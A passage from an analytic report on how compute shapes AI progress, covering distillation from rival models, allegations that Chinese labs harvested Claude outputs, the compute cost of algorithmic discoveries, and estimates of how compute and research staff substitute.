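Copied methods still leave a lab to pay for its own training run. Distillation is different because the student benefits from compute that someone else spent on the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A rival usually sees only the text. DeepSeek's own experiment shows that text can be enough. It fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, or 4.3 billion tokens, and used no reinforcement learning. (Ho's essay has this experiment using the full probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary training on sampled answers, which makes the result more relevant to rivals.)

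The table gives scores in per cent for R1, the Qwen students and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
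| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student easily beats GPT-4o at mathematics but loses to it at science and programming. Its 33.8% on GPQA isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. Anyone who looked only at the mathematics scores would greatly overestimate how much compute distillation saves. Ho finds that distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed by several times on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, in the same experiment.

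The training data partly explains the difference. Mathematics made up 49% of DeepSeek's examples, code 26% and science 1.3%. Small models can also store fewer facts, so they can learn a method for solving equations more easily than they can learn the facts of chemistry.

Some of the gain comes from learning to reason at all, which a lab could also get from its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested this by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, without a teacher. The model scored 91.6% on MATH-500, only 2.7 points below the distilled version. The gap was 7 points on GPQA and much larger on AIME, where the model scored 47.0% and the distilled version scored 72.6%. Distillation gave better results, and training the student took far less compute, but on MATH-500 reinforcement learning alone would have provided most of the distilled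 model's apparent advantage over an ordinary model.

The mathematics gain is not just the result of training on old test questions, though. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) retested the 7B student on eight sets of contest problems from 2024 to 2026. The student averaged 33.7%, against 0.8% for the Qwen model it started from. On the AIME held a year after its release, it scored 43.1%, close to its 46.5% on the 2024 AIME in the same retest.

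Training on less data lowers scores more on hard problems than on easy ones. In *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025), a 14B student trained on 105,000 examples scored 90.8% on MATH-500, 3 points below DeepSeek's 14B student. On AIME, which is harder, it scored 46.7%, 23 points below DeepSeek's student. The two projects may have differed in other ways, but a lab that wants most of R1's ability probably needs more than a small sample of its answers.

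One of Ho's two main pieces of evidence on broad ability is Olmo 3, an openly documented model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth as many training tokens. Because the models are the same size, Olmo 3 also needed roughly one-sixth as many operations, not counting compute used for the teacher model. Ho treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on the gain from distillation because other parts of Olmo's recipe may have helped. The bound isn't strict, since distillation could have contributed more than sixfold if those other parts were worse than its rivals'.

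The other evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distilled from larger models and which, judging by their speed, seem to have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though Ho notes that the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially of factual recall. OpenAI also has full access to the larger models, so an outside lab collecting text from a rival's model would probably do less well.

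### The allegations against Chinese labs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says it identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic later attributed a much larger campaign, from May to July 2026, to Alibaba.

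| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

Ho's figure of 10,000 tokens is the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's rough guess for MiniMax, and it may be badly wrong for the other labs. Even so, MiniMax could have collected about 30 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students. Lambert thinks that much text could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

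MiniMax also seems to have acted quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A published method might take months to reach another lab's products, whereas a lab with a distillation pipeline already set up can start collecting a new model's outputs the next day, though it still has to train on them.

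The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much any of the models improved. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies, but gave no measurement of the gain (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). They also said that MiniMax staff used Claude to write ordinary software, so some of MiniMax's exchanges may have been unrelated to training.

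Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but OpenAI still released GPT-5 after the period they gave.

Estimates of the money saved are no more reliable. In the CFR article on DeepSeek V4, Chris McGuire says DeepSeek saved hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but he shows no calculation. In the same article, Michael Horowitz attributes all 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, about a hundred times the number Anthropic attributed to it. DeepSeek may have collected more from other companies, since Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access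 restrictions.

Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. Its Ministry of Commerce called the September allegations groundless and said that US companies use distillation too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on an earlier accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. DeepSeek's statement about OpenAI's outputs covers only V3's pretraining and does not mention Claude.

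Some outside researchers were also sceptical when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, pointing to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The agencies have since said that K3's training data included a significant amount from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was only weeks old when Moonshot released K3 in July, so its outputs could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

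Anthropic's evidence that the labs collected a lot of text looks fairly strong. Its claim that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much less certain, and it supports the case for the export controls that Anthropic favours.

### Can copying close a tenfold gap?

Ho argues that copying helps compute-poor labs but is unlikely to make up for having a tenth of the compute. Compute-rich labs can copy from poorer ones too, especially when the poorer ones publish their models. Even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would move further ahead in that time. Ho expects distillation to help the most, reducing the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold.

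Even if Small Lab copied Big Lab's methods perfectly, its methods would only be as good as Big Lab's, so a tenfold gap in compute would still be a tenfold gap in effective compute. Distillation can shrink the gap because it lets Small Lab draw on Big Lab's compute. If distillation cut the compute Small Lab needs for training to a third, the gap would fall from tenfold to about 3.3-fold.

That conclusion is about who has the best model. Copying can still matter a great deal for the speed of algorithmic progress, even when it leaves the tenfold gap in place, as in the example of the nine and three improvements. Both labs can copy, but they don't gain equally. In that example, copying multiplies Small Lab's yearly progress by 5.2 and Big Lab's by only 1.7, because Small Lab has nine improvements to copy and Big Lab has three. Secrecy reduces this difference. The richest labs publish little about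 their methods, while DeepSeek publishes a lot, so a rich lab may find its rivals' discoveries much easier to copy than they find its own.

Ho also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in R&D by technologically similar firms raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. By extrapolation, a tenfold rise would multiply market value by only 1.6 to 2. But market value is a poor measure of technical gains, because a rival's research can improve a company's products while also taking away its customers. Ho concedes that the figures aren't directly comparable, and they shouldn't count for much here.

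The estimate for distillation is the weakest part. It rests on one experiment with narrow benchmarks, one model whose recipe changed in several ways at once, and guesses about the sizes of OpenAI's models. One of these cases measures tokens and another measures parameters. Ho calls the evidence patchy and treats the conclusion as tentative, which seems right, since a twofold or tenfold saving would be hard to rule out.

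Distillation could also become less useful, because leading labs can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers. But it could become more useful, because the Chinese labs seem to be doing more than imitating answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers also use Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. A model that learns by trial and error on such tasks isn't necessarily limited to Claude's level, though the lab training it needs its own compute for the trials.

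### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If copying saves research, followers should be able to skip many of the experiments that leaders run. Denain and Wu reason that followers would then spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other R&D compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it because its difference from OpenAI is well within the error bars.

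MiniMax's result also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them, the figure rises to about $7.20, almost the same as Z.ai's. The timing doesn't fit distillation well as an explanation either. MiniMax's spending figures end in September 2025, while the US agencies date its distillation to late 2025. The agencies say Z.ai had distilled American models by mid-2026, a year after its figures end. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's later model GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but a model can pick that up from AI-written text on the web. Both companies could have copied in other ways during the period the figures cover, for example from papers.

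The split between research and final runs may not be a good test. A lab that saves money by skipping experiments can spend it on a bigger final run or on other experiments, and only the bigger run would raise the final run's share. Copying also takes experiments, as DeepSeek's failed attempts on the way to R1 show.

Z.ai's total spending on research compute was about a twenty-fourth of OpenAI's, yet its best model of June 2026 was only seven or eight months behind. This could be because followers can skip most of the leaders' experiments, or because research compute has little effect on the speed of discovery. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many of its methods Z.ai found for itself.

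## How much compute it takes to find a better algorithm

A lab with little compute depends less on copying if it can run the experiments that lead to new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute such experiments took. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and wanted to know whether limits on compute would also slow research. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in the paper's training runs, and noted the speed of the hardware.

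The table shows six of them. The last column converts operations to dollars at the rate implied by V3's $5.6 million final run. Small experiments use chips less efficiently, so the true costs could be several times higher.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the experiments | Cost at V3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $70 |
| Rotary position embedding (encodes word order) | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $160 |
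| FlashAttention (faster attention on the same chips) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (balance model size and data) | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $180,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | $260,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | $650,000 |

The last of these used the most compute of all 36. MiniMax spent roughly $110 million on research compute in a year, enough to pay for those experiments more than a hundred times. The labs this report calls compute-poor can therefore afford the experiments behind any one of these discoveries if they know what to try, but a richer lab can try more things.

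About half of the 36 needed no more than roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed a negligible number. Most of those are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check them without training a model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. One 2021 method for splitting training across chips took few operations, but its developers tested it on the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

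Barnett also found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations. That share is probably too high, because 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure, including ten of the twelve that used the most operations.

From these results, Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. But the older innovations on the list lower its typical compute use. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the number of operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval: 1.86 to 3.38). Each of the eight innovations from 2024 used more compute than training GPT-2 did. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s.

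### What the published figures leave out

Papers mostly describe experiments that worked. DeepSeek developed five of the 36 innovations itself, and the published experiments on those five add up to about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, or $0.9 million at V3's rate. If DeepSeek's research compute cost $20 million to $40 million, as the shares at Z.ai and MiniMax would suggest, these experiments were about 2 to 5% of it. The rest would have gone on failed ideas, tuning, data, other models and anything else it didn't publish. This very rough calculation suggests that searching for a method can cost much more than the experiments in the paper.

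Academic papers can also underreport how many chips the research used. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, asked researchers how many chips they had used, and could compare the answers with the published text for 140 papers. The researchers had used more chips than they reported in 65 cases and fewer in 21. Some of the extra chips had probably run experiments that the paper left out.

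Barnett's figures also leave out much of the work of testing a method at scale, because he usually counts only the paper that introduced it. For fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, he also counts a later test. OpenAI's original experiments took 6.6 × 10²² operations, and DeepSeek's later tests of the method took 8.6 × 10²². DeepSeek evidently still had to run large experiments even though OpenAI had already shown that the idea worked.

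Barnett's biggest omission is unpublished work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These labs may have discovered methods with much larger experiments, or with many more small ones. Barnett also excludes everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

The amount of compute researchers used may also overstate how much they needed, because those with plenty of compute have little reason to economise. Barnett expects that under a strict limit they would run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner.

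### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as a small change to a data filter. The finding that half of the innovations took little compute to discover would matter much less if the most valuable ones took the most. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked at this by sorting innovations into *compute-independent* advances, which help about equally at every scale, and *compute-dependent* ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even make them worse.

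The team classed the transformer, the mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. The estimated gains were 20 to 50 for the transformer and about 7 for the mixture of experts. Estimated gains were smaller for the compute-independent methods, such as 1.7 for rotary position embedding and 2 to 4 for FlashAttention. Henry Josephson, a member of the team, concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate".

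Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was false. The original experiments on the transformer, the mixture of experts and multi-query attention each used only about 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 can perform in less than a day. Greenblatt suspects that the researchers first noticed the improvements in runs 5 to 100 times smaller.

Sanderson and colleagues' own calculation supports Greenblatt on the transformer, because it shows that the gain was already large in a very small model. They estimated the gain by comparing translation models from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The best English-to-French model of the older kind took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and a basic transformer did as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, less than a twentieth as many.

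Greenblatt also objected to the experiments, in which Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 with and without particular methods. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3, but the first version of the paper included only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention. Its gain was 0.91, meaning it did slightly worse than the baseline.

That test measured the wrong thing, because multi-query attention's inventor never expected it to lower the loss. The method makes attention heads share their keys and values, which saves memory when a model generates text. In the original 2019 experiments, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, so its main benefit was visible in small models too.

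Sanderson and colleagues later added sparse attention and a second model size. Both compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model but still did not beat the baseline. The improvement fits their theory, but going from harmful to roughly neutral is weak evidence that a method will be very valuable at a much larger scale. The revised paper also says that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent method in a small experiment, which is much closer to Greenblatt's position than Josephson's essay is.

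Greenblatt concedes that these examples may be unrepresentative, since large advances are probably the easiest to notice at small scale. Almost any experiment would reveal a gain of 20, but noise can hide a gain of 1.1. Labs may also have needed bigger experiments to develop the modern versions of all three methods. Greenblatt still expects cutting a lab's compute to slow its research substantially.

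### Gains that grow with scale

The strongest evidence that a method's value depends on compute comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress implies that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find the innovations responsible.

The study began with ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a model at a time and measure how much worse it gets. The innovations tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain in small models. Including published estimates for mixture of experts (about 2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better tokenizers (1.6-fold) still left the total under 100-fold, with a gain of more than 200-fold unexplained.

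Their explanation is that some gains grow with compute, so small experiments miss most of them. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design. With C as training compute in operations, the curves for the LSTM and an early-style transformer are:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

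The 1.9 is the loss that would remain however much compute one used. The transformer's loss falls faster because its exponent is larger. At 10¹⁶ operations the transformer reaches a loss of 4.72, and an LSTM would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations to match it, so the compute-equivalent gain is 14. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Training compute | LSTM's loss | Transformer's loss | Transformer's gain |
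|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.72 | 14× |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 4.20 | 29× |
| 10²¹ (Small Lab) | 3.46 | 2.91 | 600× |
| 10²² (Big Lab) | 3.23 | 2.73 | 1,300× |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain from switching from LSTMs to the transformer. Suppose Big Lab has ten times as much compute as Small Lab, and both switch on the same day. Big Lab gets a 1,300-fold gain and Small Lab a 600-fold gain. Measured by the LSTM compute needed to match each lab's models, Big Lab's lead grows from 10-fold to 21-fold without either lab inventing anything.

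Gundlach's team concludes that larger developers gain more from new algorithms. This is true on that measure but easy to misread, because Small Lab can still match Big Lab by using ten times as much compute, as it could before the switch, and both labs' losses have fallen by about 0.5. The 21-fold lead only means that LSTMs would be a very inefficient way to catch up.

The choice of baseline can also make a lab seem to improve its algorithms when it is only training larger models. In an example from Gundlach's team, a lab trains ever larger models of one modern design. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A study that used an old baseline would therefore credit the fastest-growing labs with algorithmic progress they hadn't made. Estimates based on benchmarks can have a related problem. *A Rosetta Stone for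 AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main method that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, and leaves testing this to future work.

The other scale-dependent innovation in the reconstruction is Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had recommended that a lab with ten times as much compute make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that both should grow roughly threefold. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ operations, but at 1.3 × 10²², the budget Gundlach's team uses for 2023, Chinchilla's is 3.7 times as efficient.

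At that budget, the team estimates a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers trained by Kaplan's rule. Multiplying this by 3.7 for Chinchilla and 2.6 for everything else gives about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the logarithm of the total. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain, and better data may explain some of the difference.

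The totals are very uncertain. The models took at most around 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating to about 100,000 times as much compute. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by 25% changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even if the curve still has to match the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better, since few people have tried to scale them. The transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the measured gain across the team's checks.

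The 88% could be too low. The team treats the mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its gain grows with compute. The gain is sevenfold at 10²² operations in one study and twentyfold at 10²⁰ in the other, so they disagree widely about its size. Forethought also cites evidence that filtering training data becomes less useful as compute grows. A lab with little compute could gain more from such a method than a lab with a lot.

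Another possibility, raised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that labs found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. The paper suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might get better and better at using small training runs. In that case, the record since 2012 would reflect what the richest labs were looking for and would be weaker evidence of what a poorer lab could discover.

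### Finding a method, proving it and profiting from it

Compute can help a lab find an idea, show that it works in large models, or benefit from using it. A method that takes little compute to find can still be far more useful to a lab with more compute. The transformer's gain was already about sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 can perform in a few seconds. A university group could have found it, but Google would have benefited more from it for some years afterwards.

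Chinchilla is a better example of a discovery that needed compute. Its improvement over Kaplan's rule was barely visible near 10²⁰ operations, and DeepMind's experiments took about 2,600 times as many operations as those in the original transformer paper. However, later researchers traced much of the error in Kaplan's rule to how OpenAI set up its small runs, so a more careful lab might have found the better rule with less compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be another example, since it failed in DeepSeek's smallest models and a lab without the compute to train larger ones might have given up.

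Forethought argues that extra compute also makes up for a lack of research skill, because a large run can show that a method is better even when it is badly implemented. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat a well-tuned LSTM by a huge margin in a large run. In a small run, the bad implementation might hide the improvement.

Proving that a method works at scale is harder because two ideas can look the same in a small test. Suppose each gives a gain of 1.2 at 10²¹ operations, but with every tenfold increase in compute, the first idea's gain grows by 30% and the second's shrinks by 20%. At 10²⁵ operations, the first idea's gain is 3.4 and the second's is 0.5, so using the second would waste half the lab's compute. Tests at several scales would probably reveal the trend, but they take more compute than one small test.

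Labs can often extrapolate such trends without running a full-sized experiment. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from training runs a thousand times smaller. But that forecast covered one training recipe, and choosing between recipes takes a separate set of runs for each. Josephson argues that the rich labs' advantage lies in experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are small by their standards but large enough to show which methods improve with scale.

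However, a lab only needs to show that a method works at the scale it intends to use. If a convincing test takes 1% of the compute of a final run, Big Lab needs 10²⁴ operations to test a method for a run of 10²⁶, and Small Lab needs 10²³ for a run of 10²⁵. If Big Lab also has ten times the research compute, both labs can run the same number of tests. Much of Big Lab's extra compute may therefore go to checking that methods work in its larger models, rather than to finding more methods. But if small tests reliably predict results at larger scales, Big Lab can run ten times as many of them as Small Lab.

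### Who made the discoveries

Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, and universities produced the other seven. Judging by where the researchers worked, about 19 came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, all of which had a great deal of compute. About seven of those 19 came from Google, including DeepMind.

Many of these discoveries didn't need the compute of the company that made them. Google's researchers ran the transformer experiments on a single machine with eight chips. Google may have invented the transformer because it employed unusually good researchers and left them free to try things. Rotary position embedding, which DeepSeek and Meta use, came from a small Chinese company called Zhuiyi.

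Compute seemed to limit what universities contributed. Six of their seven innovations took fewer than 10²¹ operations to develop, while 17 of the 29 from companies took more. The one university innovation that took more, a way of using high-quality data late in training, came from a large project that included researchers from several companies.

Six of the 36 discoveries came from China, five of them from DeepSeek. This overstates China's share of the field's discoveries, because Barnett compiled the list from work that Meta and DeepSeek cited, and developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek's discoveries were also among the more compute-intensive on the list, with four of the five using more than 8 × 10²² operations. They are therefore poor examples of discovery with little compute, even if DeepSeek had far less compute than OpenAI.

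The list is least informative about the labs that matter most here. OpenAI has one entry and Anthropic has none. OpenAI published Kaplan's scaling laws in 2020 but only an outline of how it trained o1 in 2024. A count of published methods would rank DeepSeek well ahead of both labs because it is much more open. The counts for Google and Meta are higher because they include years when both published a lot of their research.

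### Does access to compute raise research output?

Several studies compare researchers' compute with their papers and citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing. Only 39% stated both the type and the number of chips used. Among those papers from 2020 to 2023, the 20% with the most computing power had 84 to 90% of the total computing power but received only 27 to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, papers with ten times the computing power ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations.

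That apparently very small effect is on citations, not on algorithmic progress. A paper can attract citations for a useful dataset or a clever analysis that makes no model more efficient. A method that only works on thousands of chips has few potential users in universities, so academics may rarely cite it. And if OpenAI finds a way to halve its training costs and keeps it secret, the method gets no citations.

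The range of compute is also too low for this question. Hao and colleagues found that the median accepted paper on large general-purpose models used four GPUs. They also found that institutions with more computing power tended to publish more papers and receive more citations, though these institutions also differ in reputation and staff. Comparing four chips with forty tells us little about how a lab with tens of thousands of chips differs from one with a million.

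Researchers haven't always seen compute as their main constraint. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022 (*Resource Democratization*, 2024). 90% rated talent or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budgets doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. The respondents who used the most compute, who most resemble staff at AI labs, were more worried about getting enough of it. The survey also took place before ChatGPT, when the field used far less compute.

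All these studies have the problem that better researchers tend to get more compute. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) tries to get around this by using the rush to GPUs that began in 2012, when a neural network trained on them won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It treats the rush as a natural experiment because few people had expected deep learning's sudden success. According to Gelles and colleagues, the paper found that researchers from elite universities crowded out those from less prestigious ones at top AI conferences, partly because of unequal access to compute. This is evidence about who gets to take part in research, which can change without the research going any faster.

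The best causal evidence comes from outside AI. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied 711 projects that applied for time on a network of American supercomputers. A committee judged how much computing each project needed, ignoring how much was available. Each quarter, administrators then used a formula to cut the recommended amounts to fit the supply. A project that applied in a busier quarter could therefore get less than another project with the same needs.

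Projects that received 10% more computing time produced 15% more papers. The extra time also led researchers towards newer and less popular topics. Their papers appeared in equally good journals but received fewer citations, which Boudou and McKeon attribute to the unfashionable topics. Judged by citations, the extra computing time might have seemed harmful.

The result is good evidence that scientists who depend on large computers get more done with more computing time, but we can't use it to estimate how much an AI lab would gain from ten times the compute. Extrapolating from a 10% increase in computing time to a tenfold one would imply almost 30 times as many papers, which is hard to believe when the number of scientists stays the same.

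## Estimates of how research speed responds to compute

Neither Barnett's count of discoveries nor the supercomputer study gives a number for how much more compute would speed up an AI lab's research. To get one, economists use a production function, a formula that converts research inputs into progress. AI forecasters mostly use this version:

improvement per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the current efficiency of the lab's methods, K is its research compute, L is its labour and θ is a constant. F combines compute and labour into research effort. If φ is below 1, a lab with the same staff and chips every year improves its methods by a smaller percentage each year, because it finds the easy improvements first. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the speed of progress, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work.

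The *compute exponent* is the power a in the rule that research speed is proportional to K^a, where K is compute and everything else stays the same. Ten times the compute makes research 3.2 times as fast if a is 0.5, but only 26% faster if a is 0.1.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. It enters through F:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

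The share parameter γ sets the relative weight of compute. In the table, γ is 0.5, λ is 1, and the lab starts with 1 unit each of compute and labour before its compute changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed with ten times the compute | Staff needed to make up for having a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 4.6× | 2.5× |
| 1 | 32% | 3.2× | 10× |
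| 0.5 | 18% | 1.8× | no number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | 1× | no number is enough |

Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, losing compute slows research a lot and adding compute speeds it up only a little, because the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute.

The compute exponent is the percentage change in research speed from a 1% change in compute. The elasticity of substitution determines how that exponent changes as compute becomes scarcer or more plentiful relative to staff. Tom Davidson points out in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that when the inputs are balanced, the exponent equals the share parameter. In the first three rows, a 1% change in compute therefore changes the speed by about 0.5%.

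### Inferring substitution from what labs buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI labs. They collected yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. (The years they list for each lab add up to 25.) Nobody has yearly figures for how fast each lab's methods improved, so they inferred the elasticity from how labs divided their money between chips and people. The reasoning has three steps:

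1. A lab wants a certain amount of research effort at the lowest cost. Its bill is wL + rK, where w is the wage and r is the price of compute.
2. At the lowest cost, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on staff. For the F above, this means (γ/(1 − γ)) × (K/L)^(−1/σ) = r/w.
3. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)).

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line that relates compute per worker to the price of labour relative to compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, a lab uses ten times as much compute per worker and splits its budget between compute and labour as before. If σ is 2.58, it uses about 380 times as much compute per worker.

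Whitfill and Wu worried that this version ignores the growing size of AI models. A lab that trains bigger models may need bigger experiments, so the same amount of research compute pays for fewer useful tests. In their second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests on a scale close to that of the lab's own final runs:

E = x × K/T

T is the lab's training compute, and x allows for experiments that are smaller than a final run. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. Replacing K with E in the same three steps gives:

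ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

The first version gives an elasticity of 2.58, and the second gives −0.10. The 95% ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, based on the larger of the standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, so they interpret the second result as approximately zero. Compute and labour therefore look like strong substitutes in the first version and almost perfect complements in the second.

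An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper while a lab's wages and staff numbers stay the same. The lab's final runs and its research compute both grow 100-fold. If we measure research input in raw compute, the lab responded to a tenfold change in relative prices by using 100 times as much compute per worker, so σ is 2. If we instead count experiments, and each experiment grows in proportion to the final runs, then an experiment needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price and costs ten times as much. The lab still runs the same number of experiments per worker despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

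As the price of compute fell, real labs similarly spent a rising share of their money on it, and their training runs grew faster than the price fell. Whitfill and Wu note that if the raw-compute version is right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes the estimate enormously. This is a reason to doubt the raw-compute version, but not strong evidence for the other version, since both could be wrong.

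### How much the estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs that year, 28 times Whitfill and Wu's ratio. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training.

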